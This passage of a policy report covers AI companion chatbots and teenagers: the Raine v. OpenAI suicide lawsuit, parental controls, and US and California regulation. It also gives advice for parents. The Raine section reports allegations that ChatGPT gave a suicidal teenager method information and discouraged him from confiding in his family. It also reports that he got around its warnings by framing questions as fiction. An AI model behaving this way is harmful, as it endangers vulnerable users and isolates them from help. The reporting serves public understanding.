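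In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer was not a data broker and would continue to run the service. It also said that the buyer would not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any associated data.

This largely meets the states' main concern, but it leaves two gaps. A child who registered with an adult's birth date is recorded as an adult, unless the company's age checks caught it. And someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 is now an adult, so their account may transfer along with the conversations they had as a child. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, which covers more than the accounts of current minors. They had also objected to the sale of adults' sensitive conversations, which would still be transferred.

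As of 5 December the court had not approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it about his suicidal thoughts that November. They found the conversations on his phone after he died. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco for negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

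The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first encouraged Adam to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods. It says that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and suggested that his brother knew only a version of him. When Adam wanted his family to notice his distress and step in, the complaint says, the chatbot advised him against letting them see the signs. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT not only missed a warning but also discouraged the contact with other people that might have helped him.

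The Raines attribute these replies to OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that OpenAI removed a protocol that ended conversations about suicide, instructed the model to assume that users had good intentions, and shortened safety testing to release it early. They also allege that OpenAI added humanlike language and displays of empathy that kept people talking. In their amended complaint of October 2025, they pointed to changes in OpenAI's published rules for its models. An older rule required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, while a May 2024 version required it to keep the conversation going and help the user feel heard.

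The later rule is defensible because a person in distress may feel rejected by a chatbot that ends the conversation, and may have nobody else to tell. But the rule makes the person's safety depend on what the chatbot says next, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The most damaging allegation may be that OpenAI's systems scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, yet the company neither stopped the conversations nor alerted anyone, according to the complaint. If OpenAI's own software was repeatedly detecting the danger, it would be harder for the company to argue that it did not foresee how a model would respond to one boy, which would otherwise be a plausible defense.

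OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and had obtained information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform and a website. It said he had also told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and he had got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a character. The company also said its terms of use prohibited using the service for suicide or self-harm.

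Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't settle it, because a product can make an existing danger worse. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger about a hundred times and continued the conversation. The argument about misuse seems the weakest, because safeguards exist to protect users such as a suicidal 16-year-old, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself told Adam it could discuss suicide for fiction.

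OpenAI also asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests despicable. The requests were cruel to receive, but they follow from OpenAI's defence, because the company needs witnesses to Adam's life outside ChatGPT to argue that his death had other causes.

The Raines' case is still pending, so neither their account nor OpenAI's has been tested at trial. Other families have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

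### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls soon after the Raines sued, and introduced them in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The parent can also block the teenager's access during set hours and switch off voice mode or the memory of past conversations. Parents cannot read the chats, but if OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.

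The alert addresses the failure that the Raines allege, in which software flagged Adam's messages and nobody told his family. It might not have helped Adam, because his parents thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool and would have needed a reason to set up the controls. A teenager also has to agree to the link and can later undo it, although the parent gets a notification. The controls are therefore likely to work best in families that already talk about what the children do online.

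The possibility of an alert may also stop teenagers from confiding in anyone, since some of them turn to a chatbot because they are afraid of how their parents will react. OpenAI has to decide, for a very large number of users, how strong the evidence from its systems must be before staff contact a family. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.2 million people of all ages, had conversations in a given week that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

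In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as the times of day they were active, to reach teenagers whose parents had set nothing up. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, it applies the stricter settings, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age. This is a better check than asking for a birth date, but any such system will miss some teenagers and restrict some adults.

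In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media tested that October. A version for teenagers lets OpenAI set rules that adults would not accept. Character.AI tried the same approach in December 2024, but abandoned it within a year and banned minors from open-ended chat. OpenAI would find it harder to impose such a ban because teenagers also use ChatGPT for homework, which is how Adam Raine's conversations with it began.

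## What have regulators done, and what are parents advised to do?

Ruiz told Blum in 2024 that digital mental health was largely unregulated. Since then, federal and state officials have investigated or sued chatbot companies, and California has passed two laws on AI companions. No independent account describes how Ruiz has reported on these changes or what she advises parents, so the guidance below comes from other people.

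### Investigations and state lawsuits

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC wanted to know how they evaluate the chatbots' safety, how they limit children's use and its possible harms, and what they tell users and parents. It also asked how they make money from users' interactions, according to *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Ruiz had also pointed to commercial pressure as a reason for weak identity checks on peer-support platforms.

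The orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In the summer of 2026, the agency began a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). That investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in general, a much wider scope than children's use of companions.

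On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at the Senate hearing for which Torney wrote his statement. They said chatbots had encouraged their sons' suicide plans, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). The next month, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for sycophancy before release, allow independent audits, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

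Unlike a letter, a lawsuit might compel a company to act. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If a state can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is probably the hardest part of the Raines' case.

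### California's two approaches

California's legislature passed two bills on AI companions in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one, SB 243, that October. The law requires companies to have a protocol that keeps their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

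SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore counts ChatGPT and Gemini as companion chatbots, as well as Character.AI. The law's weak point is that companies owe extra duties only to users they know are minors, so a company that checks ages less carefully owes those duties to fewer users.

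The other bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering companions to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges. Newsom vetoed it, fearing that such broad restrictions might unintentionally shut minors out of these products altogether, according to Tech Policy Press. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

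Newsom was probably right about the bill's effect. Language models can produce replies their developers never intended, so few companies could show that their chatbot was not foreseeably capable of producing a harmful one. Supporters of the bill could answer that companies shouldn't sell children a product that can't be made safe for them. Character.AI made a similar decision later that month, when it said it would end open-ended chat for minors.

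### Adam's Law

In early 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected to its loopholes and to OpenAI's part in writing it. Legislators built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported the law, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

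Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. A child's account will be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, with no push notifications and, in most cases, no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

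Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or to have emotions, discouraging breaks, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Testers recorded several of these behaviours in 2025. The law also bans the sale of personal information that a company gathers from a child through the chatbot. This ban would have been relevant to Character.AI's bankruptcy.

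When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, which omits the second option. One argument for letting companies choose is that some teenagers are afraid of their parents. But a crisis line alone would be only a more direct version of what OpenAI says ChatGPT offered Adam more than 100 times.

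The two laws also appear to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties towards users known to be minors. Because the deletion has no delayed start date, it takes effect under California's usual rule on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new protections. Unless another law covers those months, companies will not have to remind children to take breaks, although they will still need a suicide protocol.

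Enforcement will be uneven too. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. Independent audits don't have to start until 2029, or until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The later date probably applies to many specialist companion companies, including some whose products worry child safety groups most.

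TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the time limits apply equally to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork and a child talking to an artificial friend. A parent can lift the limits, but only by linking an account. Another industry group said an earlier draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to follow. The final version refers instead to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is clearer, but companies must still judge when encouragement becomes excessive.

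### The federal bill

Hawley's bill, the GUARD Act, is stricter. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). All chatbots would have to verify their users' ages, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school.

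The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate on 11 May, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, 2026). There was no sign of a full Senate vote by early December, so the bill is not law.

It also competes with other proposals in Congress. The SAFE KIDS Act, which senators from both parties introduced in June, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House passed its own online safety package for children that month. In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators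 consider the House package "toothless".

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 without waiting for Congress, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have been trying to write these rules in ways that exempt some of their main products.

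### Speech, privacy and age checks

Companies could challenge either approach under the First Amendment. The California committee's staff argue that a language model generates its own replies instead of passing on a person's message, so the state may restrict what the model tells children. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 social media case that technology may weaken the link between an algorithm's output and anyone's right to free speech.

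The argument is plausible, but the staff overstate their support. They say the judge in Garcia's case rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence, when she had only declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they quote at length, also warns that restricting what AI says might violate the rights of human beings, possibly including users who want to read its replies. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was also a co-author of the bill.

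The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad. The Act's age checks are a particular problem because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. If it collects identity documents to do this, it will hold more sensitive records that someone might steal or, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed, try to buy.

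California chose a method that reveals less about users. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can have the device send apps the child's age bracket, one of four, without identifying the child. Companies that don't want to determine ages can apply the child protections to everyone. But the age bracket is accurate only if the parent sets it correctly, and apps may treat a teenager who inherits an adult's old phone as an adult.

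*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for a technology policy think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans, calling them ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. It favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. However, parental controls can fail for similar reasons. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to another federal bill, arguing that families should decide such matters themselves.

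### Should parents forbid AI companions?

Groups that advise parents disagree much as legislators do. In *Why Your Teen Shouldn’t Be Using AI Companions*, the Jed Foundation agrees with Common Sense Media that nobody under 18 should use them. The foundation, which works to prevent youth suicide, also wants a legal ban for minors and recommends that young adults avoid companions. Children and Screens is slightly less strict and advises parents to consider prohibiting them.

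The Child Mind Institute's *AI Chatbots and Teens* says that AI isn't inherently good or bad, and encourages parents to teach teenagers how chatbots work. It warns that lonely, anxious or depressed teenagers may be especially drawn to chatbots, which can reinforce harmful thinking. Scientific American notes that chatbots may also offer companionship and social practice to isolated or marginalised teenagers, so the teenagers with the most to gain may also be at greatest risk.

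People disagree partly because they have different products in mind. Forbidding Replika has little effect on a child's education, but forbidding ChatGPT also takes away a homework tool.

The product tests found serious failures in AI companions' safeguards, which supports keeping teenagers off them. But neither the tests nor the surveys compared families who banned companions with families who supervised their use, so they don't show that a ban works better. A ban seems the safer choice for a child with plenty of friends, who would lose little. If a child already depends on a companion, a sudden ban could remove a source of comfort before anything has replaced it, and might teach the child to hide the next one.

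### Talking to teenagers and spotting trouble

Even advisers who want a ban accept that some teenagers already use companions, so most guides begin by suggesting that parents talk with their child. UMass Chan Medical School suggests that parents assume their teenager uses chatbots and ask an open question, such as what they talk about, instead of whether they use them. Parents can then ask whether anything has felt uncomfortable or confusing, and how the teenager uses chatbots when upset. The Spark &amp; Stitch Institute's *AI Companions Are Talking to Kids* adds that parents can disapprove of companions and still promise that a child won't regret telling them about one.

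This advice rests mainly on clinical judgement, but it fits what is known about why teenagers confide in chatbots. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guide for parents, says that some teenagers seek advice from chatbots on personal matters they are uncomfortable raising with their families. An angry first reaction would confirm their reasons for not raising them at home. Asking first carries little risk, unless there are already signs of danger.

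Parents are also advised to use the conversation to find out which products the teenager uses and whether their accounts give their real age. Companies offer different controls, and most of these controls do nothing until a parent sets them up. The advice has fairly direct support, because testers found large differences between products and even between typing and talking to the same one.

DESIblitz advises parents to watch for changes in mood, withdrawal from other people and obsessive use. Parents can also consider whether their teenager now takes serious problems to the chatbot instead of a friend, therapist or responsible adult. Distress at losing access is another possible sign, given the grief some Reddit users described.

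Nobody has shown that these signs reliably identify harm from a chatbot. Withdrawal and low mood are also common in depression, which may have begun before the teenager used one. They are still good reasons to talk to a child's paediatrician, since a depressed teenager needs help whether or not a chatbot caused the depression.

If a child talks about suicide or self-harm, parents should seek help straight away from a mental health professional or a crisis service, even if the chatbot has already suggested one. This applies however AI companions affect most teenagers. In the US, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour, and a parent should call emergency services if a child is in immediate danger.
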